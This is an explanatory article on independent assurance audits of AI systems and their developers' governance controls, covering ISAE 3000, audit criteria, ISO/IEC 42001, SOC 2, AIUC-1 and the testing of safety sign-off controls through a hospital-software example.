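# Independent assurance audits of AI systems and their governance controls

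## What an assurance audit is and how it applies to AI

In an assurance audit, an independent practitioner tests a claim against stated criteria and gives a written conclusion, so that people who cannot check the claim themselves have grounds for relying on it. The yearly audit of a company's financial statements is a familiar example. Practitioners also audit greenhouse gas figures, sustainability reports and compliance with laws in this way, and they have begun to audit AI systems and the companies that build them. Six large technology companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

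Suppose a hospital is about to buy software that drafts summaries of patients' records. The vendor says it safety-tests every update of the AI model before release. It matters whether this is true, because a bad summary could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to. But the hospital cannot see the vendor's test logs, has nobody on staff who could interpret them, and cannot tell from an update itself whether it was tested.

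Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, advertised that its record-summarising software had a "severe hallucination rate" (a rate of serious made-up statements) of less than one per 100,000. Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that at least four hospitals in the state used the software. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, but the company denied any wrongdoing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Under the settlement terms described in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), when the company advertises such a figure, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it, or engage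 an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Disclosure helps a hospital that employs someone able to judge the method, and other hospitals can use the auditor's findings.

### The parties and the five elements

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for the accounting profession. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the main international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Narrow amendments by the IAASB (2026) change the rules on using outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, but the basic structure dates from 2013. The framework that accompanies the standard lists five elements of an assurance engagement.

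The first is a relationship between three parties. The responsible party is accountable for what is being examined, and in the hospital's case this is the vendor. The practitioner is the auditor. The intended users are those who will make decisions based on the report, here the hospital and probably other hospitals too. The vendor may be one of the users but never the only one, since a report that only the vendor reads gives no outsider any confidence. The vendor may also hire the auditor, and often does.

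The second element is a suitable subject, meaning one that an auditor can identify and measure consistently. "The vendor's testing of model updates from January to June" qualifies, but someone would first have to break "the vendor's commitment to safety" down into things that can be observed. The third element is suitable criteria, the benchmarks for the measurement. Here they would state which tests count as safety tests, what result an update must reach and who has to approve it. The hospital must be able to read these criteria.

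The fourth element is sufficient appropriate evidence. "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, and having more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, an auditor who re-runs a test has better evidence than one who asks an engineer whether the test took place. The last element is a written report with a clear conclusion.

An auditor has to consider most of this before taking the job. If the vendor refuses to share its test logs, and the auditor expects to be unable to reach a conclusion without them, the auditor must normally decline. Readers of audit reports easily miss that a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined. A hospital that signs a contract in July can learn whether the vendor tested its updates from January to June. The auditor gives no conclusion on whether the vendor will test the next update,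 which is what the hospital would most like to know.

In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) argues that ISAE 3000, a standard written by accountants, suits AI because the logic of an audit lies in the relation between a claim, the evidence and an independent opinion, whatever the claim is about. The usual objection is that AI systems are more dynamic and complex than balance sheets. Brown also notes that the European Commission modelled its audit rules for very large online platforms on ISAE 3000. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits and lobbied for that choice, so Brown is not a neutral source. Still, the text of the standard supports the narrower point that an audit can cover more than financial claims. The IAASB's own examples of possible subjects, published years before language models were sold to hospitals, include "the fitness for purpose of a software package".

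### Levels of assurance, and who does the measuring

Auditors offer two levels of confidence. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion, for instance that the vendor tested its updates as claimed. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything suggesting the claim is wrong.

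To give the hospital reasonable assurance, an auditor might compare the vendor's release log with the version numbers that customers actually received, trace a sample of updates back to their test results, and repeat some of the tests. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the release manager, read the written procedure and check that the number of test reports matches the number of updates, investigating further only if something looks wrong. Under the standard, limited assurance ranges from just above a "clearly more than inconsequential" gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, which is why the auditor must include a summary of the procedures.

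An auditor who set out to give reasonable assurance but could not get the evidence may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. Materiality, the threshold above which an error could change users' decisions, is the same for both, so a single skipped test that would matter to the hospital matters at either level.

Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples, controls have inherent weaknesses, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Auditors may also ordinarily accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, so a competent audit might miss a vendor's carefully forged test logs. Auditors do not normally express the level of assurance as a number, so they would not normally tell a hospital whether "reasonable" means 90% or 99%.

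Engagements also differ in who does the initial measurement. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor does it, usually the responsible party. For example, the vendor checks its own records and states that it tested all fourteen updates released in the half-year, and the auditor gives an opinion on that statement. In a direct engagement, the auditor counts how many of the fourteen updates the vendor tested and is the first to report the figure. Either type of engagement can provide either level of assurance.

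Attestation has the advantage that the vendor must commit itself to a statement and have its own reasonable basis for it, which cannot simply be the expectation of an audit. In a direct engagement, the auditor produces the figures itself, so it is independent of the vendor but not of the figures. Auditors of AI may still turn to direct engagements, because often nobody has yet measured the property that users care about. Brown describes another possibility, in which a specialist technical firm measures the system and a separate practitioner gives the opinion on the result.

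### Services that resemble an assurance audit

The vendor could hand the hospital several other documents, some of them with "audit" in the title, that do a different job.

One is a certificate, which records a certification body's decision that a product or management system meets a standard. For AI, the usual standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's policies, roles, risk assessments and documentation for managing AI. The hospital learns from such a certificate that the vendor has an orderly way of handling AI risks, but not whether the March update passed its tests or how accurate the summaries are. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* notes that ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard for auditing these management systems, likewise does not extend to assurance on individual AI systems.

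Agreed-upon procedures come closer to an audit. Under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the practitioner and the client agree on exact steps, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the findings. For example, the practitioner might check whether each of the fourteen updates had a test report dated before its release, and report that thirteen did and one did not. The practitioner gives no opinion on whether the missing report matters, and readers draw their own conclusions. The client also has to accept that the steps suit the purpose, whereas in an assurance engagement the auditor chooses the steps and must do more if something suspicious appears. Agreed-upon procedures can be a good choice for a hospital with capable engineers, and they remain available when nobody can find criteria good enough to support an opinion.

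The vendor's internal auditors may perform the same checks, with better access and throughout the year, and their work can improve the vendor's testing considerably. But they belong to the company making the claim, so the hospital would still be taking the vendor's word. A consultant is an outsider but has a different task, such as finding problems in the release process and recommending changes. Consultants generally work only for the client's benefit, on terms agreed with the client, so a favorable consultant's report in the vendor's sales material gives the hospital little to rely on.

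People most often confuse AI audits with model evaluation and red-teaming. An evaluator might run 5,000 test records through the software and count the errors. A red team attacks the system on purpose, looking for inputs that make it drop an allergy from the summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as measuring or characterising the properties of a system or an organisation, verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and assessment as either or both. It defines an audit as a systematic kind of assessment in which a qualified party gives assurance that information is accurate or that the auditee, the organisation under audit, meets the relevant standards. A red team's list of twelve successful attacks is valuable evidence, but the hospital cannot tell from the list alone whether twelve is many, whether the attacks worked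 on the version it is buying, or whether the vendor's own tests would have caught them. An auditor would use the list as evidence and investigate those questions.

Practitioners have not agreed on what to call these audits. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware prefers "assurance over AI" to "AI audit", because financial auditors now use AI in their own work and auditing AI is easily confused with using AI to audit. Her company calls its product an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated word in some places. The hospital would do better to ignore the title and check whether the report states the criteria, the level of assurance and a conclusion.

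### The system and the controls around it

An AI audit can examine either the system's behaviour, such as how often a medical tool's summaries are wrong and for which patients, or the organisation's governance controls. These controls are the rules, steps and checks meant to prevent, detect or correct a risk, such as a required sign-off before release. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* illustrates both with a fictional lender whose software scores loan applicants. Auditors can examine how the lender governs its data, develops its model and has staff oversee decisions. They can also feed the model difficult or varied applications and measure its outputs.

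The vendor's statement is about a control. In it, the vendor promises that testing takes place, but not that the summaries are accurate or, unless the criteria add this, that it will withhold an update that tests badly. An auditor could therefore give a clean opinion on the statement even if the hospital receives poor software.

Good controls can fail to produce a good system even when everyone follows them. Suppose the vendor tests each update thoroughly on records from many hospitals. Then this hospital reorganises its database so that discontinued drugs sit in the same field as current ones. The software starts listing both as current, even though every control worked as written. Brown gives the example of a company with excellent governance documents whose hiring model still produces biased results, which an audit of the management system would not catch.

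An AI system can also perform well when its governance controls have failed. Suppose the vendor skipped testing for four of its fourteen updates, but the current version is still accurate. An auditor who examined only the outputs would correctly report good results, and the hospital would have no warning that the next update might be untested and faulty. Brundage and colleagues treat this as a general hazard of testing AI models in isolation, where an assessor draws a conclusion about the whole from one component. They add that harm can arise from models a company uses only internally, which no test of its public products would cover. They therefore want audits to examine companies as a whole. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, an American professional body for accountants, expects engagements on functionality to be more likely at developers and engagements on governance to be more likely at businesses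 that use AI.

### What makes AI hard to audit

An invoice has the same total each time an auditor looks at it, but the hospital's software may summarise one patient's record twice and mention the allergy in only one of the summaries. Auditors therefore need to decide how many outputs make a sufficient sample. They also need to decide how large a difference in error rates between groups of patients has to be before it is material. Brown, who argues that the existing standard is basically adequate, concedes that these questions have no settled answers yet.

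A second difficulty is that AI systems keep changing, as developers adjust the model and the software around it and users find new ways to use both. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. They think governance suits periodic deep review because it changes more slowly than software, with automated monitoring for the parts that change fast. If they are right, an opinion on the vendor's release process should stay useful for longer than an opinion on any one version of its model.

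Auditors also need criteria to measure against. Financial auditors use accounting rules that a recognised body has issued and that everyone in the field knows. AI has few such rules. Measures of bias vary with the use and the legal setting, and there is no standard for how many omissions make a medical summary unsafe. Auditors of AI mostly have to use criteria written for the particular engagement, and must judge for themselves whether those criteria are suitable.

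Confidentiality is partly a reason for having audits, although it can look like another obstacle to them. The vendor has legitimate reasons to keep its test methods and security arrangements from the public. An auditor can examine them in private and publish only the conclusion, so the hospital does not need to see them. This works only if the vendor gives the auditor access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers of the most advanced AI systems usually grant such access through individual contracts with undisclosed terms, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Even with full access, an auditor would face a problem that financial auditors rarely do, because for many AI models, even the people who built them cannot tell from the inner workings how the model reached a particular output or why it made a mistake.

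## The criteria an AI audit measures against

An auditor can establish that a model dropped an allergy from a summary by comparing the summary with the patient's record, even without being able to explain why the model dropped it. To form an opinion, the auditor also needs criteria that set how many dropped allergies are too many. The criteria also determine how much the auditor has to understand about the model, since a well-written criterion replaces a question about the model's inner workings with one about what an outsider can observe.

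### Five tests of suitable criteria

ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general assurance standard, requires auditors to consider before accepting an engagement whether the criteria are suitable, and sets five tests of suitability. Criteria are relevant if they produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. They are complete if they omit nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. They are reliable if different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results with them in similar circumstances. They are neutral if they do not bias the result, and understandable if they produce results that the users can follow.

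These tests often conflict. Any two auditors will agree on how many test reports the vendor has on file, but that number is of little use to a doctor, who cares much more about whether the summaries support good care, a question on which the auditors might never agree. ISAE 3000 leaves the relative weight of the five tests to the auditor's judgement, but it rules out vague descriptions of expectations.

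Auditors may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognised expert body that consulted openly, unless something suggests otherwise. They cannot presume this of criteria that a company or an auditor writes for one engagement. Much of the work in an AI audit is therefore drafting the criteria before testing begins.

### Rewriting "our model is safe"

If the vendor of the record-summarising software tells the hospital that its model is safe, that promise fails all five tests. The hospital will take it to mean that the summaries contain no dangerous mistakes, but the vendor's engineers may mean that nobody can extract patient data from the model, or that it refuses to give harmful advice. Two auditors could test different meanings, and the vendor could choose whichever one its results support.

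The first fix is to state what the claim covers: "Version 4.2 of the software is safe when it summarises English-language hospital records of adults." An auditor now knows what to examine, but still doesn't know what counts as "safe".

So the criterion has to replace "safe" with something observable, such as "Version 4.2 does not leave out a drug allergy that appears in the patient's record." An auditor can check this for any single summary. But one omission in a million summaries would make the claim false, so no sample could confirm it.

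Adding a threshold solves that problem: "Version 4.2 leaves out a recorded drug allergy in no more than one summary per 1,000." Two auditors could still disagree. One might use tidy records from the vendor's demonstration set, and the other the abbreviated notes of a busy emergency department. One might accept "antibiotic sensitivity" as a mention of a penicillin allergy. The criterion has to fix the records and the counting rule as well:

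> We randomly selected 6,000 adult records that list a drug allergy and were created in March by five named hospitals. We had not used any of them in development. Version 4.2 left the allergy out of at most six summaries. A summary leaves out an allergy if it names neither the drug nor its class. Two pharmacists judge this separately, and a third decides when they disagree.

A limit of six omissions in the 6,000 corresponds to one per 1,000, but the count varies by chance from sample to sample. A version that really leaves out 1.5 allergies per 1,000 would still pass about one time in five. If the criterion allowed only one omission, that version would almost never pass, but a version with a true rate of 0.5 per 1,000, half the permitted rate, would fail about four times in five. Whoever writes the criterion has to decide whether it is worse to pass a bad version or fail a good one, and a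 hospital and a vendor would probably decide differently.

Two auditors would judge the final statement alike, apart from a few borderline summaries, but it is a much narrower claim than the original. It does not cover invented diagnoses, wrong doses, children's records or version 4.3. Software that copied out the whole record would pass but be useless. Further criteria for doses, diagnoses and length would fix some of these gaps but would require more testing, and they could not cover harms that nobody had thought of. Confirming the count also does not establish that one omission per 1,000 is acceptable, which clinicians, regulators or the hospital have to judge.

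The same method works on a promise about a governance control. "We test every update" might become "Between 1 January and 30 June, no update reached a customer before the release manager had signed a report showing that it met the allergy criterion." An auditor can check this mostly from records, without hiring pharmacists. The best-known published sets of criteria for AI are mostly requirements about governance controls.

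### The criterion audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) set out a detailed procedure for auditing algorithms against explicit criteria. They acknowledge that others had already suggested borrowing from financial auditing and that guidance on AI audits was beginning to appear, but they found no agreement on how auditors should do the work. All six worked with BABL AI, co-author Brown's audit firm. They had used the method under New York City's bias audit law for hiring software and had a commercial interest in the method's acceptance.

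"A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems" defines a criterion audit as an independent external evaluation that determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a standard. Laws tend to state requirements broadly. The audit criteria translate them into verifiable conditions, all of which must hold for the system to comply. Each condition must allow an unambiguous verdict, whereas the reliability test in ISAE 3000 requires only reasonable consistency. The auditor must also be able to obtain the evidence for that verdict during the engagement, so a criterion about a model's training data is unusable if the developer has deleted the data.

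Lam and colleagues want the criteria to be standardised and public, auditors to have standardised training and accreditation, and auditees to publish at least some of the results. ISAE 3000 requires only that the intended users can see the criteria, and it permits confidential reports. Lam and colleagues argue that secrecy defeats the purpose of an audit, because outsiders who cannot see how auditors work cannot tell whether the audits are any good. Outsiders then distrust the auditor instead of the company, and the auditor needs auditing in turn. Lam and colleagues would still let the amount of disclosure vary to protect security and intellectual property.

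Lam and colleagues describe two ways to audit an AI system. In direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. In indirect verification, the company tests the system and submits evidence, and the auditor judges the quality of the tests and of the policies and structures around them. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on verification. It is more efficient where a company has an internal audit team, and they think auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge how rigorous those tests were. They concede that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping.

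That choice fits poorly with their definition, which is about whether the system meets the requirements. An auditor who works by verification learns about the system mainly from the company's own tests. If the vendor tested its software only on tidy records, the auditor might not notice unless a criterion covers the choice of records. Verification therefore needs better criteria than direct testing does, because the criteria have to cover the ways the company's testing could go wrong.

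### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", which consists of policies and routines, not software.

The organisation has to define which activities its AI management system covers and whose interests they affect. Its top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must assess the risks of the organisation's AI, decide how to treat them, and separately assess how each AI system could affect individuals and society. The organisation also needs competent people and controlled documents. It must monitor its performance, carry out internal audits, have management review the results, and correct any problems.

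An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, system development, information for users and suppliers. An organisation need not adopt all of them. It compares its own controls with the list and explains in a "statement of applicability" which it has included and which it has left out.

Under one of these controls, the organisation defines and documents how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and specifies criteria for doing so. The standard sets no numerical limits, so a vendor that tolerates one missed allergy per 100 summaries could conform as fully as a vendor that tolerates one per 10,000, if its risk assessment supports the choice. A certifier's auditor can challenge a risk assessment that makes no sense, but cannot cite a limit in the standard.

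The certification audit has two stages. The auditors first review the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the documented system and whether it works. The organisation must correct any major nonconformity before it can get the certificate, but a credible plan to correct a minor one is normally enough. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal.

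Both specialist assessors and accounting firms sell this service. Schellman, an American audit firm, sought accreditation as a certifier because it expected its clients to invest heavily in AI (Accounting Today, *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*). PwC Canada (2026) announced its own certification service in February 2026, calling it the first from a Big Four accounting firm in North America.

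ISO/IEC 42006:2025 applies to certifiers and adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. An experienced management-system auditor may know how to check procedures but not what can go wrong when a developer retrains a model. Certifiers must therefore ensure that the people who conduct audits and make certification decisions have enough knowledge of AI between them. They must also allow enough time to audit the client's AI work. The standard should make certificates from different bodies more comparable, but it adds no requirements for the client's models.

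The objection in Compact is that neither standard covers individual systems, so the two cannot by themselves deliver what the EU's AI Act requires. In the second stage, a certifier's auditors may follow one product through its impact assessment, test records and approval, but they do so to find out whether the management system works. If one of a company's forty AI products performs badly, and the company has recorded the problem and is dealing with it under its own procedures, it can keep its certificate. The objection therefore holds against using the certificate as evidence about a particular product. It does not make ISO/IEC 42001 a poor set of criteria for judging how a company manages AI, which an auditor examining a system would also want to know.

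Compact instead proposes choosing criteria for each system. The auditor first decides which aspects of trustworthiness matter, then which controls would address them. For its fictional loan software, Compact picks fairness, reliability and security. Under fairness, the auditor evaluates how the lender defines and measures fairness and how it finds and reduces bias. These are sensible topics, but Compact doesn't specify which results count as a failure, so two auditors could follow the same instructions and reach opposite verdicts. Compact acknowledges that adaptable criteria can make audits inconsistent, and recommends combining recognised frameworks with clearly defined criteria for the particular use. The frameworks it names include ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006, but somebody still has to write the criteria for the system itself.

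### SOC 2 reports

Software companies, especially in the United States, often answer customers' security questions with a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. A licensed accountant examines the company's controls against criteria the AICPA publishes and gives an opinion. Unlike an ISO certificate, a SOC 2 report therefore comes from an assurance engagement in the full sense.

*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists five categories of "trust services criteria": security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is the usual core of a report, and the company chooses which other categories to add. The hospital should look for processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. A vendor can leave this category out and still truthfully advertise a SOC 2 report.

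The company also writes a description of its system that covers the service, the software and infrastructure, the people, the data, the main commitments to customers, and the controls. It includes any controls that customers must operate themselves, such as having a doctor check each summary. The auditor compares the description with a separate set of description criteria.

The company's commitments appear in the middle of a long document, but they are important because they give the company a large say in what its auditor measures. The auditor uses the trust services criteria to judge whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company meets those commitments. The AICPA's text is the same for every vendor, but one that has promised its customers "commercially reasonable accuracy" has set itself a lower standard than one that has promised to meet the allergy criterion.

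A Type 1 report covers a single date. The auditor gives an opinion on the description and on design effectiveness, meaning whether the controls would work if staff carried them out as written. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and adds an opinion on operating effectiveness, meaning whether staff did carry out the controls as written. It also lists the auditor's tests and their results. The hospital could learn from a Type 1 report dated 30 June that the vendor had a sensible sign-off rule on that day, and from a Type 2 report for the preceding half-year that the auditor found an update without a signature.

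The AICPA has proposed new criteria that include "points of focus" on AI. According to Umesh (October 2026), the draft covers subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, training data management, prompt manipulation (wording an input so that a model disobeys its instructions) and data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns). The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. It has also proposed new description criteria, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). An earlier AICPA report, which NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, summarised, had urged accountants to help develop criteria for AI.

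In the existing framework, points of focus help an auditor apply a criterion but are not themselves requirements. If that stays the same, an auditor will have a clear reason to ask whether the vendor monitors its model for declining accuracy, but no figure for how much decline is too much.

### AIUC-1 and the joint offering with the AICPA

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the AI itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with little supervision. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

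Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the requirements and helps it close the gaps. AIUC then runs technical tests that imitate real attacks and failures. These check for made-up statements, data leaks, harmful outputs, unsafe tool use and vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An outside auditor then examines the evidence and determines whether the company conforms. Schellman was the first firm authorised to do this, so it has a stake in the scheme. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, by the British certification company BSI, describes BSI's similar role in auditing policies, processes and operational controls.

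AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between the annual audits. Of the sets of criteria in this section, AIUC-1 is the most direct attempt to keep up with systems that change. But the security specialist Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well.

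Zeltser's larger criticisms closely match the tests of suitable criteria. Because AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, vendors can classify their own products and choose which one to submit. It is unclear whether the record-summarising software, which only drafts text, qualifies as an agent. If a certificate does not name the agent, model version, tools and data it covers, a buyer cannot tell whether it applies to the product on offer. Zeltser also notes that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains.

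AIUC's neutrality is also a problem, because it writes the criteria, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It could gain customers by making the criteria easier to meet. AIUC's founders reply that lax criteria would cost them money, because they would have to pay for the failures of the agents they insured. This gives AIUC an incentive to keep the criteria strict where it has sold a policy that covers the harm, but the incentive is weaker for certified agents it does not insure and for harms to people who cannot claim.

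In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and includes the quarterly retests (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai, who runs Schellman, calls the offering a promising step but warns that better methods do not guarantee competent or independent assessors. The offering is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

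Combining an accountant's opinion on controls with a technical test of an agent makes sense, because each provides something the other lacks. But calling the combination an "assurance certification" could confuse buyers. A hospital that receives both parts should not assume the accountant's opinion covers the agent's test results unless the opinion expressly includes them.

### Frameworks and catalogues without a verdict

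The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary guidance that groups desirable outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that an organisation has shown a system to be valid and reliable before deploying it. The framework does not specify what evidence would be enough, and Zeltser notes that it offers no direct route to certification. A vendor's claim to "follow the NIST framework" therefore needs rewriting into specific criteria, much as "our model is safe" does. The framework is more useful for checking whether those drafting the criteria have forgotten anything.

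The AI Controls Matrix, published in 2025 by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, is a catalogue of 243 control objectives in 18 domains, with a questionnaire that companies can use to assess themselves. It helps auditors most by dividing responsibility among the cloud provider, the model's developer, the maker of the application and the customer. The hospital's vendor may have built its software on another company's model. If that company changes the model and allergies start to disappear from summaries, the auditor needs to know whose control should have caught the error. A completed questionnaire is only the vendor's account of itself, but the alliance also lists the results of outside assessments in its public STAR registry. It added AIUC-1 certification to the registry in June 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

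### A company's own safety policy as the benchmark

Auditors can also assess a company against its own rules. Several frontier AI developers, which build the most advanced general-purpose models, publish policies stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they apply before release. Outside reviewers have begun to compare developers' conduct with these policies.

A company's own policies fit its models and decisions more closely than a general standard can. They also let auditors check whether the company did what it promised, which outsiders often care about. But these policies can be less exact than they look. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* places a model in a higher risk category if it could give novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Two well-informed auditors could disagree about whether the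 help in the same experiment was meaningful.

An auditee that writes its own criteria can choose commitments it already meets, leave out risks it handles badly, and change the text when a commitment becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework expressly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such flexibility may be justified, since early policies contain mistakes and knowledge of the risks improves. But an audit against the policy in force at the time doesn't show whether a revision improved the policy or weakened it.

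Suppose the hospital's vendor has a release policy that allows one missed allergy per 1,000 summaries. In April an update misses three per 1,000. The vendor raises its limit to five and releases the update the next day. An auditor who applies the policy in force on each date will report full compliance from January to June.

An auditor can fix the criteria to a dated version before the audit period begins, then report every later change and what the results would have been under the old version. The auditor can also require the report to state that the company wrote the criteria. Under ISAE 3000, criteria written for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they produce information that would mislead the intended users. If a company's policy omits a product's main danger, the auditor should therefore ask the company to add it, and decline the engagement if the company refuses and the result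 would mislead those users.

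## Testing whether governance controls work

Once the criteria for a governance control are clear, auditors follow a set order to test whether the control works. They identify what could go wrong, find the control meant to prevent it, judge whether that control would work if people followed it as written, and then check whether people followed it.

Suppose the hospital's vendor built its summarising software on a model from a larger AI developer. The developer made 40 releases last year, three of them new models and the rest smaller updates. Its policy requires a member of the safety team to review the test results and sign a report before any release reaches customers. The developer claims it followed this policy all year. An auditor can check whether somebody signed a report before each release without being able to build the model or explain why it behaves as it does.

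### A method from financial auditing

This way of testing controls comes from the audit of company accounts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires the management of every listed company to assess its internal control over financial reporting each year, meaning the rules and checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. At larger companies, an independent auditor must also attest to that assessment. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, sets out how to do this in its standard on control audits, *AS 2201*.

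A typical financial control requires a second employee to approve every large payment. A safety sign-off is similar, since someone with authority checks a decision before it takes effect and records the check. An auditor can therefore test both with similar methods, although it is much easier to tell whether a payment was correct than whether a model was safe to release.

### From a risk to a control

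Section 404 auditors start with the accounts as a whole, identify where a serious misstatement could arise, and work down to the controls that should prevent or catch it. They test only the controls that matter to their conclusion, and they can usually skip a control that duplicates another.

The developer's auditor would likewise start with the possible harms. A new release might omit drug allergies from summaries more often than its predecessor did, or it might help someone make a weapon. An engineer under pressure might also release a version without telling the safety team. The safety review addresses the first two dangers only if the tests cover them, and it cannot address the third. The developer needs another control for that, such as deployment software that blocks any version without a signature.

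An auditor who started from the developer's list of controls would test only what the developer had thought of. In Journal of Accountancy, Supkis Cheek describes a "scope negotiation" before an AI examination, in which the vendor considers its risks and what it is trying to guard against. The vendor knows its product best, but the auditor should draw up a separate list of risks and compare the two, because a risk that the vendor overlooked probably has no control.

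The auditor also has to consider the company as a whole. Under AS 2201, auditors evaluate whether top management has sound ethical values and whether the board exercises oversight. They pay particular attention to management override, in which a senior person bypasses a control that binds everyone else. At the developer, the auditor would want to know who can order a release over the safety team's objection and whether anyone would record the override.

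### Testing the design

Auditors usually test design effectiveness with a walkthrough. They follow one item through the whole process, using the same documents and software as the staff, and question staff at each important step.

The auditor might follow a single update from an engineer's first change to its arrival at the hospital, and ask what would make the reviewer refuse to sign, what happens when the tests finish late, and whether engineers can still change anything after the signature. If they can, customers might be using versions that nobody reviewed, even if the developer has 40 genuine signatures on 40 thorough reviews.

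A control can also work well but address the wrong risk. Suppose the safety team properly checks that each of the 40 releases refuses to help with weapons, but nobody looks for missing allergies. An auditor who went straight to the signatures would find a flawless record, so auditors test the control's design first. Technical knowledge also matters most at this step. Anyone can see that a review happened after the release, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a set of tests would reveal that a model can help make a weapon.

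### Testing the operation

Operating effectiveness, which a Type 2 report covers, also depends on whether the people running the control had the necessary authority and competence. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance.

Inquiry means asking people. If the head of safety tells the auditor that the team reviews every release, that person may be describing the policy rather than the practice, may not know about an exception, or may be lying. They also work for the company whose claim is in question. AS 2201 therefore does not allow auditors to conclude from inquiry alone that a control is effective. Inquiry still helps auditors find out where to look, for example when an engineer mentions "emergency releases".

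Observation means watching the control in action. The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, warns that observation covers only the moment when it takes place, and that people may act differently when watched. For example, a reviewer who usually skims the test results will probably read them all with an auditor in the room.

Inspection means examining records. The auditor compares the version number and date on each signed report with those in the release log. This works for reviews that took place months ago. It would expose a report signed the day after release, but a signature doesn't prove that the reviewer read anything.

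In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats the control. Suppose the developer's policy forbids the release of any version that fails more than 2% of its safety tests. The auditor applies the rule to the test results that the reviewer had, and finds a signed report for a version that failed 3%. An auditor who only inspected the signature would have missed this. However, reperformance here repeats only the review, not the tests, so if the test results were wrong, the auditor will probably make the same mistake as the reviewer.

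A signed review may still have been done poorly, and the records sometimes show evidence of this. A reviewer may have signed a 60-page report four minutes after receiving it, or pasted the same comments into ten reports. The auditor can also ask how often the safety team has delayed or refused a release. If the team approved all 40 releases without asking a question, either every release was good or the team approves releases without properly reviewing them. The auditor can't tell which from the signatures alone and would have to reperform some of the reviews, preferably with a specialist.

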